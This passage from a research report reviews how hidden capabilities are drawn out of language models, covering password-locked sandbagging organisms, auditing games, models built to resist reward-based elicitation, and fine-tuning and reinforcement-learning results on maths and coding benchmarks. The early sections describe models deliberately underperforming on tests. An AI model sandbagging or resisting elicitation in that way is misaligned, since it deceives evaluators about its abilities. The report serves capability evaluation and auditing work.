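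A model's makers can also suppress an ability in subjects they leave out of the locking data. When Greenblatt and colleagues left out a subject, the model still performed badly on it without the password, and unlocking it took about as many examples as usual. In a test with a less artificial trigger, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. A few good Spanish examples restored its performance.

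### What rewards recovered

Sometimes nobody can write a good demonstration, but a program or a person can recognise a good answer. To imitate this situation, Greenblatt and colleagues gave the locked models no demonstrations and only marked their attempts right or wrong. In one method, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems once each, and they fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. They repeated this 50 times. They also tried a form of preference training that compared pairs of the model's own attempts.

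Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. They recovered less from the mathematics model, which imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B hardly ever solves a MATH problem. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models to produce random text when the password was missing, and training with rewards recovered nothing from these models.

Expert iteration depends heavily on the model's initial success rate. If a locked model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, it gets about 32 of 640 right, and the best 64 consist of those 32 and another 32 chosen at random from the failures. Half of the training examples are then correct, ten times the original share, so the next round starts from a better model. If the success rate is 1 in 10,000, a round has only about a 6% chance of producing any success, so most rounds would train the model on 64 of its own failures.

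Measuring pass@k before training has the same weakness. The models that produced random text could solve the problems when given the password, but without it they would not have produced a correct answer in any practical number of attempts. A pass@k of zero therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability.

Rewards also required far more data than demonstrations. Fifty rounds of 640 attempts used 32,000 marked answers, for a result that one good example could often match. When Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a few mediocre solutions and then used rewards, it often reached a high score in fewer steps. Finer marks helped less. For code, they had GPT-3.5 rate each program from 1 to 5, which sped up learning at first but eventually lowered the number of correct programs, because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

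### Locks that are there from the start

All of these models had learned the good behaviour before anyone locked them, and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes that are easy to undo. To test whether this explained the results, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million weights, on an artificial task. Each problem consisted of four digits and the names of functions to apply to them in turn. Without the password, the model had to treat 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing.

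Some of the models learned all 32 functions first and were locked later through fine-tuning. Others trained on the locked data from the beginning, so they never went through a stage in which they simply did the task well. This second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but the number of demonstrations was still small, and they did eventually unlock.

This suggests that the main experiments made elicitation look somewhat easier than it would be for an ability hidden throughout training. But the test is limited because its model, which has 18 million weights and looks up functions on digits, is very different from a language model. Greenblatt and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with realistic pretraining.

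### Repeating the test on larger models

The largest repeat so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them with password locks, and another team had to find out which ones were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. Both locked models were made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, and imitated a version with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on a set of computer-security puzzles.

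As in 2024, one correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore the hidden performance in both models. Cedar always ended up scoring higher than it did with its password. The testers learned during the contest that one demonstration was enough for Cedar, but they ran out of time to try it on Oak's puzzles. The organisers confirmed the result afterwards.

Oak's results also show that the size of a gain can be misleading. The password raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 13 percentage points, and training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, so the gap recovered was roughly 270% by the formula above. If the password score was accurate, unlocking could account for at most 13 of those points. That score may have been too low, since Oak with its password scored 8 points below the original Llama model on a group of reasoning problems. Either way, an evaluator who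 attributed the whole gain to deliberate hiding would have overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

Models with no lock also improved. One demonstration raised an unlocked model's score by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Several models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Even though the testers could train the models, they misclassified three of the five. They wrongly continued to suspect one unlocked model because of its gain on the science questions. They ran out of time for the training that would probably have corrected their judgments of Oak and another unlocked model. Fine-tuning was good at bringing abilities out but much worse at showing whether a model had been hiding them or had never received a good example.

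Training on one task and testing on another gave different results for the two locked models. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the security puzzles by 17 points. For Oak, demonstrations from other tasks had almost no effect on the puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, but they had locked their models on both the training and the test subjects. Oak performed normally on most other tasks, so it could fit demonstrations of those tasks with little change to how it handled the puzzles. An evaluator who trains on a related task to save money could miss an ability hidden as narrowly as Oak's.

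Refusal removal did not help with either model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests got worse. Both models had been attempting the task and giving the kind of mistaken answer a smaller model would give, rather than refusing. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden performance this way, but they often used training data much closer to the test.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) extended the test to eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They locked each one on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap, depending on the model, and larger models did not appear harder to unlock.

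However, their locks were probably easier to undo than those of Greenblatt and colleagues. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model lost 98 percentage points when the password was missing, so it answered at most 2% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it still recognises the right answer and avoids it. A locked model that imitates a weaker one need not work out the right answer at all.

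Training with rewards has recovered hidden capabilities less consistently than training on demonstrations. Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) and Finke and colleagues have built models that resist some kinds of elicitation, so recovery is not guaranteed. The models in *Exploration Hacking* reason before answering, unlike those in the 2024 study. Fine-tuning them on good demonstrations quickly restored the capabilities that rewards had failed to bring out.

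### How far planted hiding resembles natural hiding

Most open-weight models underperform for ordinary reasons. Their developers may not have trained them on a task, or may have trained them in a style that does not suit it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are less informative about these cases than about deliberate sandbagging, because good answers are unusually salient in a locked model. They mean that a locked model, though unlikely to answer well without the password, is still more likely to do so than a model that underperforms for ordinary reasons, because the researchers had just trained it to give good answers.

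By contrast, a model might have read scattered forum posts about an obscure programming language but never written a program in it. It may have most of the necessary knowledge, but it has not learned a complete behaviour that a single example could elicit. It might need hundreds of demonstrations, and some of them would probably teach it things it did not know. Evaluators cannot infer how many it would need from the finding that one example can be enough.

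Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even the locked behaviour was an attempt at the right kind of answer, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. A model with a natural gap in its behaviour might never make such an attempt, and reinforcement learning would then do worse than it did in these experiments.

When a capability is hidden on purpose, the mechanism inside the model can be very simple. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which they made sandbag through prompts, fine-tuning or rewards. In 28 of 33 cases, changing the model's internal state along a single direction, at one point in its calculation, restored the hidden performance. Nobody has shown that natural underperformance works like this, and it may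 depend on context in much more complicated ways.

Le and colleagues made models hide abilities through prompting, fine-tuning and rewards, and found that the hiding corresponded to a different internal direction for each method. A correction fitted to models prompted to sandbag did not work on models locked by fine-tuning. The study did not test any model that had started to hide an ability without being made to. If the hiding differs this much between methods, success against one of them is weak evidence about models that hide abilities on their own.

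In a post about the 2024 study, Roger and Greenblatt also worry that a model sandbagging in pursuit of its own goals might give good answers on the tasks it is trained on but keep failing elsewhere. A password-locked model has no goals that depend on how it generalises, which may be why training on algebra so readily unlocked geometry. They are more optimistic about scale, because more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. On balance, they expect demonstrations to work well on current kinds of model whenever the good answer is salient.

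The experiments also don't cover a developer who wants to deceive an auditor. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their locks against further training, and Roger and Greenblatt think a company determined to hide an ability could probably rig a fine-tuning test. An auditor who has access only to such a company's fine-tuning service has to trust that the service trains the real model as claimed. With published weights, the auditor can at least run the training independently.

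## Training experiments with demonstrations and tool trajectories

Ordinary released models have no password score to show how much capability training could recover, so researchers must infer latent capability from other evidence, such as how little training is needed to raise scores. In mathematics, training on about a thousand worked solutions raised one open-weight model's score on competition problems by 20 to 40 points. In software work, training on tool trajectories has added 14 to 42 points. However, many of the solutions and trajectories came from stronger models, so some of the gain may come from learning new skills rather than recovering latent ones.

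### A thousand good examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued early on for training with small sets of demonstrations. The team trained LLaMa 65B, a pretrained-only model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers. Three-quarters came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of existing assistants, and rated them as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong evidence that post-training mostly teaches format, a view they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

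The study's comparison of five models left out the untuned LLaMa, so there is no score from before training. The study also measured which answers people preferred, and format can affect that a lot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) instead used tasks with right and wrong answers, including mathematics. About 100 training examples fixed most errors of style and format, but the answers were still wrong. Reasoning kept improving with more examples.

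Two studies in 2025 extended the claim to hard mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They chose 1,000 for training, mostly by removing questions that Qwen models could already solve and favouring long reasoning across many subjects. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0% and the MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 92.6%. Forcing the trained model to reason past the point where it would have stopped raised its AIME score to 56.7%, but this further gain came from more test-time computation, not from the training.

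Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on solutions to 817 problems that even strong reasoning models often failed. People and models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions, and the team kept those that explained the important steps and checked their own results. Training raised the model's accuracy from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. Training the same model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions instead lowered its AIME accuracy to 6.5%, so an evaluator who used poor demonstrations could measure less capability than the model showed before training.

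Both teams argue that the examples activated an ability the models already had. In support of this, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of s1's 1,000 training answers correct, so the model is unlikely to have gained much from the answers themselves. It probably learned to reason at length and check its work.

### The same models under one test

The two papers report different AIME scores for the same starting model, 26.7% and 16.5%. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few lucky answers make a large difference. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested all the models the same way and averaged eight attempts per problem. The models included s1.1, which Muennighoff and colleagues had trained on the s1 questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini.

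| AIME 2024 problems | Untuned | s1 | s1.1 | LIMO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 71.9% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium (10) | 13.8% | 58.8% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 98.8% |
| Hard (12) | 1.0% | 8.3% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 78.1% |
| Extremely hard (4) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| All 30 | 14.6% | 35.8% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 78.8% |

The gains are real, though s1 scored well below its published figure, and they varied widely with problem difficulty. A thousand demonstrations took the model from failing most medium problems to solving nearly all of them, but left it far behind R1 on the hard ones. The zeros on the extremely hard problems are less informative than they look, because Sun and colleagues sorted the problems by how well these models did on them.

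Scores rose with more data in Sun and colleagues' own training runs, from 8.3% with 100 examples (worse than no training) to 55.7% with 1,000 and 66.7% with 10,000. Muennighoff and colleagues had reported no substantial gain from training on all 59,000 of their examples rather than their chosen 1,000. But their 95% confidence interval ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, which is too wide to show whether the extra data helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not think such results refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, since reaching a higher score may require more information.

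Careful selection of training examples mattered less than the original papers suggest. Sun and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 long R1 solutions from a single branch of mathematics, and scores ranged only from 51.0% for calculus to 58.6% for geometry. Training on problems that resembled the test gave 56.0%, compared with 55.7% for a general mixture. Muennighoff and colleagues found a larger difference. Their model scored 36.7% when trained on 1,000 random examples from their pool and 50.0% when trained on their selection. Sun and colleagues had already removed incorrect solutions, which may have left less for careful selection to improve.

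Calculus solutions seem unlikely to have taught the model the geometry it needed. The habit of reasoning at length and checking often presumably carried over, which fits elicitation. Other evidence points against elicitation. Given eight attempts at each problem, the untuned model solved only 33% of the problems at least once, compared with 78% for s1.1 and 88% for LIMO. In Du and colleagues' experiment on grade-school problems, the untuned model could already solve everything that training made reliable, given enough tries. Here, it failed in all eight tries on most of the newly solved problems. Muennighoff and colleagues also took the most common answer from up to 64 attempts by the untuned model, and it still did worse than s1. Both tests could miss a right answer that the untuned model gives only once in a hundred attempts.

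Replacing Gemini's solutions to the same 1,000 questions with R1's added about 20 points. R1's solutions may have taught the model more, or their style may have brought out more of what the model could already do. Weak demonstrations also held back the locked models, which certainly had the ability. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to get the untuned model to reason at the same length without showing it a stronger model's solutions.

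### Whether the model had seen the problems

To test the importance of pretraining, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH-500. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on much better mathematical and programming data, so the result supports the view that the examples work only if the model already has the knowledge. The two models' post-training may also have differed, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of pretraining.

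Critics suspect that this knowledge included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and Qwen2.5-7B for 21.2%, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2024, the two Qwen models completed 20.0% and 13.3% of the problems, and Llama completed none. No model completed any of the AIME 2025 problems. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-weight model that s1 and LIMO started from, but it belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family.

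Recall could therefore be mistaken for a latent skill. This is a serious worry for MATH-500, but less so for AIME, because the gains also appear on newer problems. Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments on AIME 2025, and 1,000 demonstrations again brought the model close to a perfect score on the medium problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the s1.1 data. The model scored 19.0% on AIME 2024 and 21.0% on AIME 2025, a difference well within the variation between runs. Qwen2.5 may still have seen many similar problems in pretraining, but in that case it had learned to solve a kind of problem and not just memorized particular answers, which is close to the elicitation claim.

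### What a tool trajectory contains

To repair a large program, a model uses a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. A tool trajectory usually starts with a description of the problem. Each turn then contains brief reasoning, an action such as a search or an edit, and the tool's reply. The last action submits the changed code. The successful trajectories in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes training on the reasoning and actions in such trajectories, so that the model learns to respond to the tools.

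Researchers usually collect trajectories by running a strong model on many tasks and keeping the attempts that pass the project's tests. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% succeeded. They then kept at most three trajectories per task, leaving 5,016 in total, because a model trained on too many solutions to easy tasks performs worse.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) notes that a run that passes the tests often contains mistakes that the strong model later corrected, and a student that imitates the whole run may learn those mistakes too. But a student that never sees a mistake has no chance to learn how to recover from one. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) selected trajectories by the usefulness of their steps and by their length. Training on 1,800 of them gave scores up to 10.8 points higher than training on runs selected only for success.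 *SWE-Prime* (2026) likewise selected only 10% of the successful trajectories for training.

The simplest thing a student can learn from these records is how to use the tools, including the exact form of each command. It can also learn the strong model's habits. Yang and colleagues trained one small model on problems described in the style of ordinary bug reports and another on problems whose descriptions included a failing test. The strong model had less need to reproduce the bug when it was given the test, and the second student learned the same shortcut. On 500 new problems, the first student tried to reproduce the bug 379 times and the second 127 times.

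Models can also learn facts about particular software from trajectories. Yang and colleagues further trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 700 trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library, and its score on later SymPy problems rose from 33.3% to 42.4%. The test had only 22 problems, so the gain was about two problems.

### SWE-Gym and SWE-smith

Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. A model solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests. SWE-bench Lite is an easier set of 300 problems. Pan et al. and Yang et al. took their training tasks from other projects, so the models could not copy a repair from the training data.

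Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained programming model, on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the OpenHands scaffold unchanged, the model's score rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite. Part of the change was that the model kept working for longer. Its average run on Lite grew from 15.5 turns to 29.3, and the share of Verified runs in which it got stuck repeating an action fell from 29.4% to 23.8%.

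Results with a second scaffold suggest that the untuned model was much better at repairing code than its OpenHands score implied. Moatless Tools takes a model through a fixed series of stages, which leaves the model less planning to do. With this scaffold, the untuned model solved 19.0% of Lite, more than the fine-tuned model solved with OpenHands after training on 491 trajectories. Much of what the training added could therefore have been the ability to work in OpenHands, although the two setups may have solved different problems. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) also found that the choice of scaffold mattered more than the size of the model.

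Yang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on their 5,016 trajectories, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score on Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same scaffold, SWE-agent, so training closed about 65% of the gap between the Qwen model's original score and Claude's.

The student model's remaining failures often involved tool use. More than a quarter of its runs contained a string of at least ten repeated commands, compared with under 4% of Claude's, and 53% of its failures involved hitting a limit on steps or cost. When it finished a run without hitting a limit, it was right 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%. The student may therefore be almost as good as its teacher at the repairs themselves, though the runs it finished may have been the easier ones. When Yang and colleagues changed the scaffold to discourage repetition, the score did not improve,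 so the model may have been repeating itself because it could not produce a useful next command.

### Stronger results in 2026

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 61.4% on Verified after training on a stronger model's trajectories and then with rewards. Pan and colleagues' 20.6%, the best published result for Qwen2.5-Coder models of this size a little over a year earlier, was about a third of that. Trajectories do not explain the whole rise, because the scaffolds differed and the rewards contributed. But an evaluator who had relied on the 2024 result would have greatly underestimated what people could do with weights that were already public.

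Training on trajectories alone has produced similar scores. *SWE-Lego* used 18,000 trajectories to reach 52.6% with Qwen3-32B and 42.2% with Qwen3-8B. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists OpenSWE-32B at 62.4% after supervised fine-tuning. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports scores before and after training for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which rose 42 points, from 22.0% to 64.0%.

The amount of data has also grown quickly. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from the model GLM-5.2. They came from several scaffolds and covered programming, web search and office work. A model trained this way is less likely to depend on one scaffold's commands, though its score could still reflect general practice with tools. To see how much of the score comes from that practice, an evaluator could test the model before and after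 training, each time using several scaffolds, including one that does most of the planning for it.

### When the data comes from a stronger model

*SWE-Master* describes its training as eliciting an ability, while *SWE-Lego* describes supervised fine-tuning as distilling knowledge from stronger agents. Both used trajectories from a stronger system, and either process could explain a higher score. A trajectory from Claude may show a Qwen model how to use a skill it already has, or it may contain a debugging method that Qwen would never have found. The same ambiguity applies to *SWE-Next* (2026), which used 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. LIMA avoids distillation from a stronger model because its training answers came from people, but people can also teach a model something new.

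Training a model on its own successful attempts avoids the need for a stronger model to supply demonstrations. Pan and colleagues tried this using Moatless Tools, giving each model 30 attempts at each task and training it on the ones that passed. After two rounds, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose only from 19.0% to 19.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 7.0% to 10.0%. With OpenHands, they added 868 of the fine-tuned model's own successes to the 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, and the score fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

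These results suggest that the stronger models' trajectories supplied something the Qwen model could not easily produce by itself, but they do not prove that it was new knowledge. Pan and colleagues had limited computing power and used a simple method, and they expected better results from more advanced reinforcement learning. A low success rate also gives reinforcement learning few successful attempts to learn from, as with the locked models.

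The distinction matters when evaluators apply the results to other models, though it may seem unimportant to someone deciding whether to release a model, because an outsider can pay for a stronger model's trajectories and get the higher score either way. Qwen2.5-Coder could learn from much better models. Developers of the best model in a field don't have that option and should not expect a gain of 30 or 40 points from imitation. OpenAI got a null result when it tried imitation training on gpt-oss. A teacher that is good at ordinary programming may also refuse to demonstrate a hazardous task or be bad at it, in which case a large gain on SWE-bench is weak evidence of how much the same kind of training would add on that task.

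## Training experiments with rewards

When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen models on the models' own successful repairs instead of a stronger model's, the scores hardly improved. In mathematics, more advanced reinforcement learning has raised open-weight models' scores by tens of points without showing them any worked solutions. Such a gain looks like strong evidence that the ability was latent, because the model learns only from its own attempts. Researchers have disputed this since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems and models of up to 32 billion weights.

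### Why rewards need a success

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so called because a program can check each answer. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight or sixteen, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The most common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

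Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs. They trained tiny models, most with 10.7 million weights, on 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a locked chest, but a few chests need a hammer. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers wrote all the games, so they could control how often the games showed a player switching tools at that point.

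Training with rewards taught 9 of 10 models to switch when players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions and the groups were small. None of 90 runs taught this when players switched in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training even made switching rarer, because using the key still worked most of the time and kept earning rewards.

The number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch best predicted whether a run would learn the switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning it with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The models had seemed unable to discover it at the original budget because they had not tried it often enough.

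The threshold of 35 successful groups changed with the training settings and is unlikely to hold for large language models, but it illustrates how quickly the number of attempts needed grows as successes become rarer. A model that solves a type of problem in 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in about a third of its groups of eight, so it needs about 830 attempts to produce 35 successful groups. A model with a success rate of 0.1% needs about 35,000. An evaluator who could run only a few thousand attempts might conclude that the model with the lower rate lacked the ability.

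Rewards can still improve a model's behavior on a kind of problem where it never succeeded in training. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from other obstacles to change tools after repeated failures.

### Measuring success over many attempts

To find out whether a success was possible before training, researchers give the untrained model many attempts and calculate pass@k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

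pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Evaluators don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the standard estimator, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, set out:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the failed attempts. The fraction is therefore the share of possible selections that contain no success. A test's score is the average over its problems. n must be at least k.

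The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right value on average. Replacing p with c/n in the first formula gives values that are too low on average when k is more than 1. Suppose one of four attempts is correct and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts include the correct one, so the unbiased estimate is 0.5. The first formula would give 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44.

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises by 75 percentage points and pass@64 by less than 4. The model is now far more useful to someone who asks once, but it could already solve the task before training.

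Failures are harder to interpret because a small number of attempts can miss a rare success. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), but a 64% chance in 1,024 (pass@1,024). *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a trained model does something new, researchers usually can't tell whether the starting model could not do it, did it only rarely, or had examples of it in its pretraining data.

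### Untrained models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On mathematics problems, they compared pretrained-only versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 (7 to 32 billion weights) with versions that other groups had trained with rewards. Both received the same prompts, without worked examples. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained-only versions overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts.

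On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the pretrained-only model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its reward-trained version at k = 128. Models trained with stronger methods led their starting models by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as k increased. In one of the team's own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although most of those experiments started from models that had already received some post-training.

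On AIME 2024, the starting model solved nearly all the problems that the reward-trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, they found that a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its starting model at every k they plotted, which suggests that the solutions taught it something new.

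Smaller replications have added little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after reward training on 30 problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls the result decisive, but the drop in pass@64 is a difference of only one problem.

### New solutions hidden by losses

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that longer training led to solutions the starting model did not find under extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped before the model had explored enough. The ProRL team also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

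*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such losses can hide real gains. If a model's true success rate on a problem is near 1/8, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot expand what the model can solve, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so damage its performance on other problems. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests by only 0.4 points, to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

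Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number it could solve fell. Some of the newly solved problems may reflect luck, because a starting model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts still has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

A further experiment is harder to explain by luck. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. Under GRPO these groups would have taught the model nothing. In their version every failure received a reward of −1, without subtracting the group average, so training made those wrong answers less likely and left more probability for others. They then built a method, called BBG, that gives most of its weight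 to such problems:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1, start | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, start | Pass@256, ordinary rewards | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Training with rewards therefore does not always lower pass@256. However, BBG clearly beat the starting model at 256 attempts only on AIME 2025, where a ten-point difference is three problems. All the runs used the same set of training problems and models of about the same size. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model could solve before training but not after, because gains on other problems can hide these losses in the total score.

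### Combining skills the model already has

A model may almost never solve a problem even if it can do every step. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will probably all fail. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed 35% of the time without having learned any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this effect to explain how practice on solvable problems can make others solvable.

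Combining the steps may itself be a skill that models can learn from rewards. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to combine skills they already had. The improvement carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Imitation training on the same data produced neither result, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that models can learn something new through reinforcement learning.

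Other experiments found narrower limits on what models learn from rewards. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen demonstrations of two-part problems learned through rewards to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that knew the separate skills and had seen no combined examples did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

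Results were better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that reward-trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. How far a model can extend its skills seems to depend on the task and on which combinations it has already seen.

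### Where the balance lies in late 2026

The most detailed comparison of released models supports much of Yue and colleagues' account. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reward-trained models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length before answering. Each model made eight attempts at every physics and mathematics problem, under several limits on answer length. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

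change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing measures whether the model answers before it runs out of tokens, and reliability measures how often a finished answer is right. Reach uses the problems that the starting model or the trained model finished and got wrong all eight times. It is the trained model's score on the problems the starting model failed this way, minus the starting model's score on the problems the trained model failed this way.

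At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap without training. For sixteen of the trained models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers at the length limit used in training. Reliability on physics rose in all sixteen. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

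Luck also explains some of the problems that only the trained model solved. Yang gave the starting models 56 more attempts at each of 121 such physics problems, and they solved 87. Yang then checked the remaining 34, along with 23 problems from a separate comparison, and judged that only 5 of the 144 involved physics that the starting model had got wrong in every available attempt.

Trained models usually became more accurate by following through on steps that the starting model already produced. Yang had a language model identify the decisive step in 26 successful solutions, and all of these steps also appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the step appeared even in wrong attempts that did not follow it through. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that reward training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic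 errors largely unchanged.

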